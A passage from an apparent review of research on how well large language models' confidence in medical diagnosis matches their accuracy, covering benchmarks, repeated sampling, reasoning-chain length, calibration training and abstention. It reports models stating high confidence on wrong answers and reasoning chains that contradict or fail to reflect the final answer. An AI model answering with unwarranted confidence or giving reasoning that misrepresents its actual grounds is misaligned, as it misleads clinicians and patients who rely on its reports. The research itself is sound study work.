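Newer models do better on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 questions each from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical exams, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model explained and gave its answer. The researchers then sent the question and answer back and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

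| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. A hospital that chose its model by accuracy alone would miss this. The calibration ranking deserves less weight than it seems to, though, since third, fourth and fifth place are only 0.003 apart. Boie and colleagues calculated the ECE separately for each specialty, and with 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance.

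The differences between specialties were larger. The mean ECE was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A single confidence threshold for a whole hospital would therefore let through more errors in some departments than in others. Boie and colleagues suggest that the training data or the style of the questions could explain the gap, but they didn't test either explanation. They also didn't report error discrimination, so we can't tell from their results which model's scores would be best for choosing cases to review.

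Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, put 500 questions from the same collection to five models. GPT-5 was right on 82.8% and stated an average confidence of 80.9%, so it was slightly underconfident. GPT-4o was right on 78.4% with an average confidence of 90.9%, and Mistral-7B on 49.8% with 98.7%. High-confidence errors made up 3.4% of GPT-5's answers, 18.0% of GPT-4o's and 49.8% of Mistral's. That is about one in five of GPT-5's errors, five in six of GPT-4o's and nearly all of Mistral's. Flagging answers with low stated confidence could therefore catch most of GPT-5's errors, but it would probably also send many right answers for review, because the model's average confidence was only 81%.

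Warnings in the prompt that the clinical details might be incomplete barely changed any model's confidence. When the researchers removed the correct option from each question, Llama-3's stated confidence still averaged 97%, while the token probability of its answers averaged 28%, close to the 25% that each of four equally likely options would get. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86% and its token probability 88%. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide token probabilities for GPT-5, so the researchers couldn't compare the two measures for that model.

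### The ultrasound comparison

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared stated confidence with repeated sampling on the same cases. They took 94 multiple-choice quizzes from a Korean ultrasound society, each with images and a line or two about the patient, and ran four models 20 times on each case. They also tested a hybrid measure that multiplies the share of runs choosing each option by the average confidence stated in those runs. The option with the highest product is the answer, and the product is its confidence. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, and 8 choose B with 90%, A scores 48% and B scores 36%, so the answer is A with 48% confidence.

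Each cell gives the AUROC for errors, with the ECE in brackets.

| Model and majority-vote accuracy | Stated in the first run | Share of runs that agree | Entropy score | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 72% | 0.53 (0.21) | 0.79 (0.17) | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.12) |
| GPT-5, 68% | 0.72 (0.18) | 0.74 (0.21) | 0.76 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.10) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 55% | 0.71 (0.34) | 0.67 (0.30) | 0.67 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.19) |
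| GPT-4o, 47% | 0.60 (0.47) | 0.58 (0.41) | 0.58 (0.38) | 0.63 (0.36) |

Sampling clearly helped with Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was close to useless. For the other three models, the differences in AUROC are too small to mean much with 94 cases. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's hybrid score, for example, runs from 0.67 to 0.87. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid after collecting these data, so it needs a test on new cases. Part of its advantage in calibration may arise because multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a lower one, which would offset these models' overconfidence.

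GPT-5's stated confidence had an ECE of about 0.06 on Boie and colleagues' exam questions and 0.18 here. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best calibrated of the six models Boie and colleagues tested, had an ECE of 0.34 on ultrasound cases. Good calibration on written exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be well calibrated on harder cases with images.

An AUROC of 0.77 is useful but modest. If confidence scores for right and wrong answers both follow bell curves of the same width, and the model is right 68% of the time, as GPT-5 was here, referring the least confident 30% of cases to clinicians would catch about 55% of the errors. Accuracy on the remaining cases, which no clinician would review, would rise to about 80%.

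### Why agreement is not proof

Sample consistency measures how strongly a model favours an answer over its alternatives. If the model has learned something false, it can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the answers should vary. But a model that has seen flu far more often may answer "flu" in every run, which gives 100% consistency even though nobody could diagnose the patient from a fever alone.

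*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher semantic entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but the AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.58. Semantic entropy can flag an error only when a model's answers vary in meaning, and on these questions the wrong answers varied little. The effect was milder in the ultrasound study. Taking a majority vote raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 49% to 55%, which suggests that many of its errors varied from run to run. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy didn't improve, and Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the model repeating the same errors.

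Asking several different models may not avoid this, because they can make the same errors. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues tested 34 models from different companies on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions (*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, 2026). The models were right 74% of the time on average, but their most common answer was wrong on 16 questions. If their errors had been independent, half or more of the models would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one question. Like the members of an ensemble, the models share much of their training data, and several of the 34 were different sizes or versions of the same model.

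Agreement between models still helped indicate whether an answer was right. When the most common answer was right, a median of 88% of the models chose it, compared with 56% when it was wrong. Flagging questions with weak agreement would therefore have caught most of the cases where the most common answer was wrong. Farajiamiri and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the share of models that agreed and the share that were right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two shares are identical whenever the most common answer is right, as it was for 153 of the 169 questions.

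The researchers then gave every model the same report on each question, which a separate program had compiled from a radiology reference site. Average accuracy rose to 81%, and the median share of models choosing the most common answer rose from 85% to 97%. But the number of questions on which the majority was wrong also rose, from 16 to 20. On 11 questions the models agreed more strongly than before on a wrong answer. There were three cases in which at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right, up from one. These numbers are small, but a misleading report could plausibly mislead every model that receives it. Diagnostic systems often look up references before they answer, and models in such a system agree partly because they have read the same source.

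Three radiologists rated how serious each of these wrong answers would be for patients, and 72% of the ratings were moderate or high. But the radiologists agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, so that share is a rough estimate at best.

### From multiple choice to open diagnosis

Most of the recent results come from multiple-choice questions, which differ from diagnosis in ways that affect confidence. The right answer is always on the list, a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and there are no synonyms for the same diagnosis to group together. Han and colleagues had to exclude 236 of their 330 quizzes because those quizzes had no answer options.

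Ren and colleagues tested 27 ways of measuring confidence in open-ended diagnosis. They used 583 cases from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (dialogues between doctors and patients) and MedQA (licensing-exam questions, with the answer options removed). They revealed each case in six steps, from a single sentence to the full record, and asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis at each step.

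No measure worked best on every dataset. Verbalised confidence detected errors better than token probability and sample consistency on DDXPlus and MediTOD, but it did poorly on MedQA, where sample consistency was best. Llama-3.1's token entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50, equal to chance, on DDXPlus. The best measure therefore differed between the exam questions and the dialogues, even though the exam questions had no answer options. This is a reason for caution in using exam results to choose a measure for a clinic.

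GPT-4.1's average verbalised confidence also rose closely with its accuracy as it received more of the case, with correlations of 0.98 or more in all three collections. For the share of runs that agreed, the correlation was 0.83 on MedQA but only 0.11 on DDXPlus. Each correlation uses only six points and describes averages, so it doesn't show that the measure can identify individual errors. The results do suggest that verbalised confidence responds to missing information in a way that agreement between repeated answers may not.

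Ren and colleagues built a method called MedConf around this idea. After the model names a disease, a program looks up the disease's usual symptoms. The model marks each symptom as supported by the patient's account, contradicted by it or missing, and then states a confidence based on those marks. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model diagnosed appendicitis with a confidence of 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms were missing. The missing symptoms also give a clinician who receives the case a list of what to ask next. On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC for errors was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average is a lenient baseline because it includes methods that were no better than chance, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also beat the best of the 27.

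### Choosing a measure for flagging

The choice of measure depends first on access to the model. A hospital that runs an open model on questions with a fixed list of answers can start with token probability, which requires almost no extra computation. For free-text diagnoses, or a rented model whose token probabilities are unavailable, the best-supported choice is sample consistency or semantic entropy, with answers grouped by meaning. Adding the model's stated confidence takes little more computation and may help. Stated confidence is too unreliable across models and tasks to be the only flag, unless the hospital has tested it on its own cases.

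Han and colleagues found that about ten runs per case were enough for stable results. With GPT-5, one run took an average of 71 seconds and 6,300 tokens, and ten took 16 minutes and 64,000 tokens. GPT-4o needed one minute for ten runs, but its scores were barely useful. Doing the runs in parallel would shorten the wait but use just as many tokens. A department with 1,000 cases a day would use about 64 million tokens daily. It could save many of them by starting with three runs and continuing only if they disagree. Neither three runs nor ten would catch an error that the model repeats every time.

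## What the reasoning chain reveals about correctness

Running a model ten times on every case takes a lot of computation, but a reasoning model writes a long reasoning chain in a single run. If some feature of that chain, such as its length, correlates with wrong answers, a hospital could use it to flag cases after one run.

Three claims about reasoning are easy to confuse, though any of them can be true without the others. The first is that writing out the steps makes answers more accurate. The second is that it improves the confidence estimate. The third is that the chain shows how the model reached its answer, so that a clinician who checks the steps is checking the actual basis for the answer.

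There is good evidence that reasoning models diagnose more accurately than ordinary models. In *Mind the Gap*, DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning chains, answered 83.9% of diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 76.6% for Llama 3.3 itself. On questions about procedures and operations, both scored 63%. But the reasoning models' confidence was not consistently better calibrated than that of ordinary models. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but worse calibrated.

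### Longer chains and wrong answers

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested the full-size DeepSeek R1 on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and read its reasoning chains. The model answered 93 correctly. Its chains averaged 3,648 characters for correct answers and 8,118 for the seven wrong ones, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations (p = 0.032). Moëll and colleagues propose treating a chain under about 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable.

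If both sets of lengths followed bell curves, chain length would detect errors with an AUROC of about 0.83. Flagging every chain over 5,000 characters would send about 30 of the 100 cases to a clinician and catch five of the seven errors. That would be useful, but seven errors are far too few to rely on, and the researchers picked the cutoff after seeing the data. Length also depends on the question and the model, so a cutoff in characters won't carry over to another system.

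### Self-posed questions and second thoughts

Testoni and Calixto ran a larger test in *Mind the Gap*. They counted the tokens in each chain, the self-directed questions, and the uses of the word "Wait", which often comes before a change of direction. They then fitted a simple regression on 40% of the exam questions to turn these counts into a confidence score, and tested it on the rest. Each cell below gives the AUROC for errors in six common specialties, with the ECE in brackets.

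| Signal | Runs per question | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.16) |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.69 (0.10) | 0.77 (0.13) |
| Chain features | 1 | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.04) |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.07) |

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the reasoning chain contained information about errors that the answer's probability did not. Under the previous section's bell-curve assumption, and with 15% of answers wrong, referring the least confident fifth of cases would catch about 39% of errors using the probability of the whole answer, 53% using the chain features and 60% using semantic entropy. For s1.1-32B, the chain features ranked errors no better than the answer's probability did. In the five less common specialties, the method again worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped little for s1.1-32B.

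The low ECE of the chain features deserves little weight because the regression was fitted to answers marked right or wrong, which builds in a recalibration step that the other three signals lacked.

The fitted formulas, with each count rescaled, show how far the features depend on the model:

- DeepSeek-R1-70B: confidence = 0.83 − 0.09 × length − 0.02 × questions − 0.08 × "Wait"
- s1.1-32B: confidence = 0.86 − 0.15 × length − 0.02 × questions + 0.07 × "Wait"

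Among chains of equal length, more uses of "Wait" predicted a lower chance of a right answer in one model and a higher chance in the other. Perhaps one model writes the word when it is stuck and the other when it catches a mistake. The coefficient for self-posed questions also changed sign for s1.1-32B when the researchers used a different kind of regression. Only the coefficient for length had the same sign in both models and both regressions, which agrees with the smaller DeepSeek study.

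A hospital could therefore try chain length as a first signal, fitting it to its own model and cases and refitting it whenever the supplier changes the model. Some commercial suppliers hide the reasoning text but usually still report the number of reasoning tokens billed, so length may be available when the text isn't. None of these studies tested whether length adds anything when a hospital already has semantic entropy, so the only argument for using it is that it takes less computation.

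### Does reasoning improve the confidence estimate?

A feature of the reasoning chain can help an outside program spot errors even if reasoning doesn't make the model's own confidence more accurate. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence of eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 60.5% of questions correctly, but its average confidence was 94.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved calibration little or not at all, on average, in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

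Platt scaling helped far more, cutting the ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones, but it left the ranking of cases unchanged (see the section on recalibration). To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a score for whether the answer was grounded in the image. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors by an average of 5.3 points, and by 7.3 on open questions. Checking the answer against the image provided information about errors that additional reasoning text had not. These models write a reasoning chain only when prompted, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

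Results from epilepsy are more favourable to reasoning. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, gave eight models 1,269 descriptions of seizures and asked how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They calculated confidence as one minus the normalised entropy of the seven likelihoods. The table shows the change from a plain prompt.

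| Prompt | Median gain in F1 | Average gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples with answers | 6.5% | 13.8% |
| Examples with an epilepsy specialist's worked reasoning | 9.5% | 21% |
| Five chains, keeping the most typical | 10.0% | 35.3% |

Confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy with worked reasoning, and more than three times as much with five chains. The two columns use different scales, so this difference alone doesn't show overconfidence. A model that gives one region 70% and the other six 5% each has a confidence of only 0.41 on this measure. If the models spread their likelihoods too widely at first, some increase in confidence was warranted. Brier scores also improved with both of the last two prompts, so the likelihoods became better overall, but that score alone doesn't show how much of the gain was in calibration.

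Another of Dani and colleagues' tests shows more clearly that confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. Telling the model that it was an expert epileptologist, with no worked reasoning, raised confidence by similar amounts in GPT-4 (9%) and Mixtral (8%), but GPT-4's F1 score rose by 13.7% and Mixtral's by only 4.5%.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which normally suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The researchers measured each model's confidence by how often its answers agreed over 15 runs and found that even the best models were overconfident.

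That study prompted every model to reason step by step, so its results can't isolate the chain's effect. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its long training in reasoning. V3 scored 50%, two points from R1's score, but that gap is too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions. Newer models may well do better on these questions. The study shows that a model can write out its steps on every question and still repeat its errors with confidence.

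### How a chain can raise confidence without raising accuracy

A language model chooses each word in the light of everything already on the page, including its own earlier words. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over all the chains the model might have written:

P(answer | case) = Σ P(chain | case) × P(answer | case, chain)

Suppose a model is diagnosing an elderly patient who is short of breath, and 60% of its possible chains conclude that she has pneumonia and 40% that she has heart failure. Once a chain ends with "so this is pneumonia", the model will almost certainly answer pneumonia, and the token probability of that answer may be 99%. That figure measures how well the answer follows from the chain. It does not reflect the 40% of chains that would have concluded heart failure, which only repeated runs can reveal. This probably explains part of semantic entropy's advantage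 in the table of chain features.

Stated confidence can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the chain begins with pneumonia as a first guess, with a probability of 60%, and then notes that the patient's cough, fast pulse and crackling lungs all fit. These findings fit heart failure about equally well, so each has a likelihood ratio near 1 and the probability should stay near 60%. But the chain contains three sentences that seem to favour pneumonia and none against it. A reader who took each finding to be twice as likely in pneumonia as in heart failure would multiply the odds of 1.5 by eight and arrive at 92%. The same error can affect the model's stated confidence, which is generated from those sentences, and the judgement of the clinician who reads them.

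Moëll and colleagues describe this pattern in several of DeepSeek R1's errors. For a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile, the chain kept returning to a complete bowel blockage present from birth, although a baby with that condition would have fallen ill much sooner. For a patient with porphyria, a skin-blistering disease, it treated a normal iron test as a reason to reject the standard treatment. Both chains contained correct facts and plausible links between them. A long chain may therefore make an answer more persuasive but less likely to be right.

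### Whether the chain shows the real grounds

The baby's case is also the clearest evidence that a model's final answer can contradict its reasoning chain. DeepSeek R1's chain ended at the correct option, A, but the model then answered B. This happened once in 100 questions. A program could catch such cases with almost no extra computation by comparing the chain's conclusion with the final answer and escalating any mismatch.

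Right answers can also rest on wrong reasons. In the epilepsy study, GPT-4 and Mixtral were almost equally accurate, with average F1 scores of 52% and 51%. A clinician reviewed 81 explanations from each model and rated 57% of GPT-4's as fully correct but only 30% of Mixtral's. The clinician found faulty logic in 21% of GPT-4's explanations and 38% of Mixtral's. About 76% of GPT-4's citations were accurate, against 19% of Mixtral's. If the answers depended on the reasons given in the explanations, such a large gap in explanation quality should have produced a larger gap in accuracy. Because the study used a single reviewer and two older models, the exact percentages matter less than the contrast.

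An example in *Mind the Gap* shows how hard it is to tell reasoning from justification. A tall 28-year-old man with loose joints has a sudden ripping pain in his chest, and the question asks which heart murmur he is likely to have. The prompt required the response to start with a letter, and DeepSeek-R1-70B's response, as printed, has "C" before the chain. If the model generated it in that order, the chain could not have produced the answer. The chain alternates between diagnoses and includes the correct inference that a torn aorta would cause a diastolic murmur, but then rules this out on the ground that none of the options is diastolic, although option B is. It ends with a reason for C and the conclusion that this makes sense. The man's build suggests Marfan syndrome, which often comes with a floppy mitral valve and the murmur in option A, so C is probably wrong as well.

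To establish what an answer depended on, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes, because reading the chain is not enough. They can remove a finding described as decisive in the chain. If the answer stays the same, that finding was probably not the reason for it. They can also add a misleading hint and, if the answer changes, check whether the chain mentions the hint. None of the reviews of chains described here ran either test, so they show that explanations can be wrong or inconsistent, but not how often they omit the real reasons for an answer.

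A reasoning chain can still help a clinician, who can check its factual claims whether or not they influenced the answer. One of Kim and colleagues' questions involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. DeepSeek-R1's chain contains the false claim that staff can measure blood pressure on the forehead, an error any nurse would notice. Such an error is a reason to doubt the answer, but the absence of visible errors is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

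### Training a model to state its chances

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more likely. Since the reward depends only on the answer, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns the same reward as a wrong answer given with low confidence.

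A Brier-type reward changes this. The method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) asks for a confidence p after each answer and pays

reward = c − (p − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right on 70% of similar problems, stating 70% costs it an average of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 99% costs 0.29. The average cost is always lowest when p equals the true chance of being right. The reward also needs the first c, because without it a model could earn full marks by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

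In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of this training on two models from the company Cohere, using mathematics problems with numerical answers. They argue that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it estimate different things and need different targets. Before reasoning, the model has only the problem to go on, so CALIBER trains that estimate towards the share of attempts that succeed. Afterwards the model also has an answer, so the target is whether that answer is right. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target before reasoning is 75% for all eight, and the target afterwards is 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the two wrong ones.

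| Training | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors | 30B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.21 | 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Reward for right answers only | 78.9% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 83.3% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 82.8% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Confidence after reasoning only (RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.09 | 0.75 | 82.6% | 0.03 | 0.81 |
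| Both (CALIBER) | 78.0% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 81.7% | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Rewarding only right answers made both models more accurate but left their stated confidence almost useless for finding errors. This is the best evidence here that better reasoning does not necessarily make a model's stated confidence more useful.

The larger model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC near chance, much like the model in the first section that gives every case the same confidence. This may be partly a failure of training, since Finlay and colleagues found that estimates made before reasoning tend to collapse to a few values unless the model practises them first. But even a perfect estimate made before reasoning gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, so only an estimate made afterwards can distinguish them.

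The change in CALIBER's confidence during a run roughly measures what the reasoning chain and answer add. On general-knowledge and science questions outside its training, the smaller model's confidence rose an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction, but they differ by only 8.6 points, so most of the model's confidence came from the question.

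Swapping the two targets worsened calibration for both models on all three sets of unfamiliar questions, which supports the argument for matching them. But the models' confidence was uneven at separating correct answers from errors on these sets, and the smaller CALIBER model's AUROC was 0.59 on difficult science questions. None of the tests involved medicine, where this kind of training would also need many cases with confirmed diagnoses.

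### Trained confidence on medical images

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues applied a related method to questions about medical images in *Just how sure are you?* (2026). They trained two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each of 4,000 training questions ten times, then trained its stated confidence towards the share of answers that were right. They repeated this with the image blacked out, with the wrong options replaced, and with both changes at once. An extra term in the training objective made confidence fall when removing the image reduced accuracy. Without that term, MedGemma's AUROC for detecting errors on the training benchmark dropped by about a fifth. Much of the gain therefore came from teaching the model whether its answer depended on the image.

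| Test questions | MedGemma: accuracy after training | AUROC for errors, before → after | Qwen2-VL: accuracy after training | AUROC for errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (the training benchmark) | 80.5% | 0.63 → 0.93 | 66.0% | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.53 → 0.64 | 49.0% | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| MedXpertQA (multi-step clinical reasoning) | 23.4% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 19.4% | 0.50 → 0.49 |

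The trained confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well on familiar questions, moderately on a new set, and not at all on questions that need several steps of clinical reasoning. These multi-step questions are probably closest to the cases where a clinician would want help.

However, the failure has a simpler explanation than the number of steps. With accuracy near 20%, the models were doing little better than guessing. If nearly every answer is a guess, the correct ones are correct by luck, and no confidence score can identify them. Even the best possible confidence estimates would be about 20% for every question, so every question would go to a clinician.

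By that standard the training partly worked. Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE. On the multi-step questions, this upper limit fell from 89% to 42% for MedGemma and from 99% to 51% for Qwen2-VL. A 70% confidence threshold would therefore flag many of these cases, whereas most would have passed with the original models.

The lower confidence may come from the training objective rather than from the models recognising hard questions. Senoglu and colleagues also added a term that pulls every confidence towards 50%, and in MedGemma's training it had four times the weight of the Brier term. These two terms alone would put confidence at 60% on a question the model always gets right and at 40% on one it always gets wrong. The term for the missing image can widen that range, but the pull towards 50% probably explains why MedGemma's ECE on the training benchmark rose from 0.15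 to 0.18 while its ranking of errors improved so much.

Both models are small, and they wrote only a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer. It is not yet known whether calibration training works for long clinical reasoning. A fair test would need multi-step cases that the model gets right about half the time, so that there are enough correct and incorrect answers to check whether confidence scores distinguish them.

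## Whether diagnostic models withhold an answer when they should

A confidence score has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. The trained models in the previous section gave more useful confidence levels, but they still answered every question. A hospital can add a program that withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, or it can allow the model itself to reply "I don't know". Anyone who describes symptoms to an ordinary chatbot depends on the model to withhold an answer.

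### Two reasons to abstain and two errors

A model should abstain if the record doesn't contain enough information to decide, or if the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it. The patient needs another test in the first case, as with the disconnected heart lead, and a specialist in the second, as with the newborn's tracing. If the model's only output is "I don't know", the clinician has to work out which problem caused it.

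There are also two ways to get the decision wrong. A false answer is one that the model should have withheld, and a needless abstention withholds an answer that the model should have given. The rates are

false-answer rate = cases wrongly answered / all cases the model should withhold

needless-abstention rate = cases wrongly withheld / all cases the model should answer

Here a question is "wrongly answered" if the model should have abstained, even if its guess was right. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, because a model can avoid wrongly answering by never answering and avoid needless abstentions by always answering.

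Experts can mark in advance the cases where a model should withhold an answer because the patient's record is inadequate. Cases where the model lacks the necessary knowledge are harder to test because they differ between models. For these, researchers have to check whether the withheld answers would have been wrong often enough to justify a clinician's review, which depends on how much harm the errors would cause and how much work the reviews would take.

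### Questions that the record doesn't answer

In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) measured both errors with 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the referrals without seeing the reports, so 154 of the questions had no answer in the report. Each of 13 language models had to either copy the passage that answered the question or mark the question unanswerable.

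F1, the usual score for this task, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct passage and gives full marks for a correct abstention. It combines the decision to answer with the quality of the answer, so it can hide large differences between models.

| Model | F1 | False answers (of 154) | Needless abstentions (of 460) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.75 | 19 (12%) | 46 (10%) |
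| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 18 (12%) | 59 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.71 | 25 (16%) | 26 (6%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 35 (23%) | 28 (6%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.68 | 40 (26%) | 60 (13%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same F1, but Sonnet gave 17 fewer false answers and abstained needlessly 31 more times. Sonnet is the better choice if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a needless abstention. DeepSeek V3.2 abstained needlessly about as often as Sonnet and gave more than twice as many false answers, so no weighting of the two errors would favour it. Only three models, including Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2, gave significantly more false answers than Sonnet, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

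Across all the models, 13% of questions led to a false answer or a needless abstention, while only 2% led to an answer from entirely the wrong passage. The models could usually find the right passage, and more of their outright failures came from misjudging whether one existed. This task is easier than diagnosis, though, because the model only has to find what a radiologist has already written.

### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

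A model can also face a list of diagnoses that doesn't include the right one. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) created this situation by replacing the correct option in medical questions with a way to abstain, worded as "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They tested 17 models on two collections of exam questions and on difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

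On the real cases, GPT-5.2 was given three wrong diagnoses and a fourth option that let it avoid choosing one. It chose the fourth option slightly more than 50% of the time when it was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it chose a wrong diagnosis. Random guessing would select the fourth option 25% of the time. Most other models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often, and adding "I don't know" to the options made wrong answers more common.

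Part of the drop may occur because models read the options literally. A model that recognises the disease and sees that it isn't listed can truthfully choose "None of the above", but "I don't know" would be false. Choosing a disease the patient doesn't have is still worse than choosing an inexact way to abstain. For a hospital, this means that the wording of the option matters and that a button labelled "ask a clinician" may get the least use.

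Guo, Yan and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as the gap between a model's accuracy when the right answer is listed and its abstention rate when the right answer is missing. They report that this gap grows with model size. That is partly arithmetic, because a tiny model that guesses at random has low accuracy, which keeps the gap small. GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o, which chose "None of the above" in 30% of the real cases. But all four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, abstained less often than they would have by choosing at random, so size alone did not fix the problem.

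Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised abstention by an average of 8.5 percentage points on one exam collection but only 2.4 on the real cases, where it also lowered accuracy by 2 points. A model that always abstained would score perfectly on the questions with the right answer removed, so those questions measure only how often a model gives a false answer.

### When abstaining pays

The examination that Spanish doctors take to enter specialty training, the MIR, penalises wrong answers. A correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. A candidate with a probability p of being right can expect

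3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

points from answering, so it pays to answer whenever p is above 25%.

In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave 1,552 questions from eight of these exams to four open models small enough to run on one graphics card. The researchers didn't tell the models about the penalty, but decided afterwards which answers to leave blank, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option. A model's highest probability among four options can't be less than 25%, so applying the rule directly would never produce a blank. For each exam, they therefore sorted the model's answers on the other seven into ten groups by confidence and used the accuracy of the matching group as p.

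Abstaining never improved a score, because even the least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time. The best model, Gemma-3-27B, answered every question and scored 67.7 out of 100, which means about 76% of its answers were right. Leaving every wrong answer blank and keeping every right one would have added only 8 points. In 2023 its score would have ranked about 1,628th in the country, with 43 of 45 specialties still open.

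The exam's penalty is too small to make abstaining worthwhile for models this accurate, so these results don't show that the models' confidence is useless. At the 80% threshold in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the same confidence scores might justify many referrals.

MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, was less overconfident but also less accurate, and its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Another AI model compared the four models' explanations with physicians' comments on some of the questions and flagged an unsound reason for rejecting another option in 13% to 38% of right answers. Confidence did not indicate which answers had this flaw, so a confidence threshold would not withhold them.

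### RadLE 2.0

Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a test of difficult scans from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Its first version had 50 cases and measured only accuracy. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% in November 2025.

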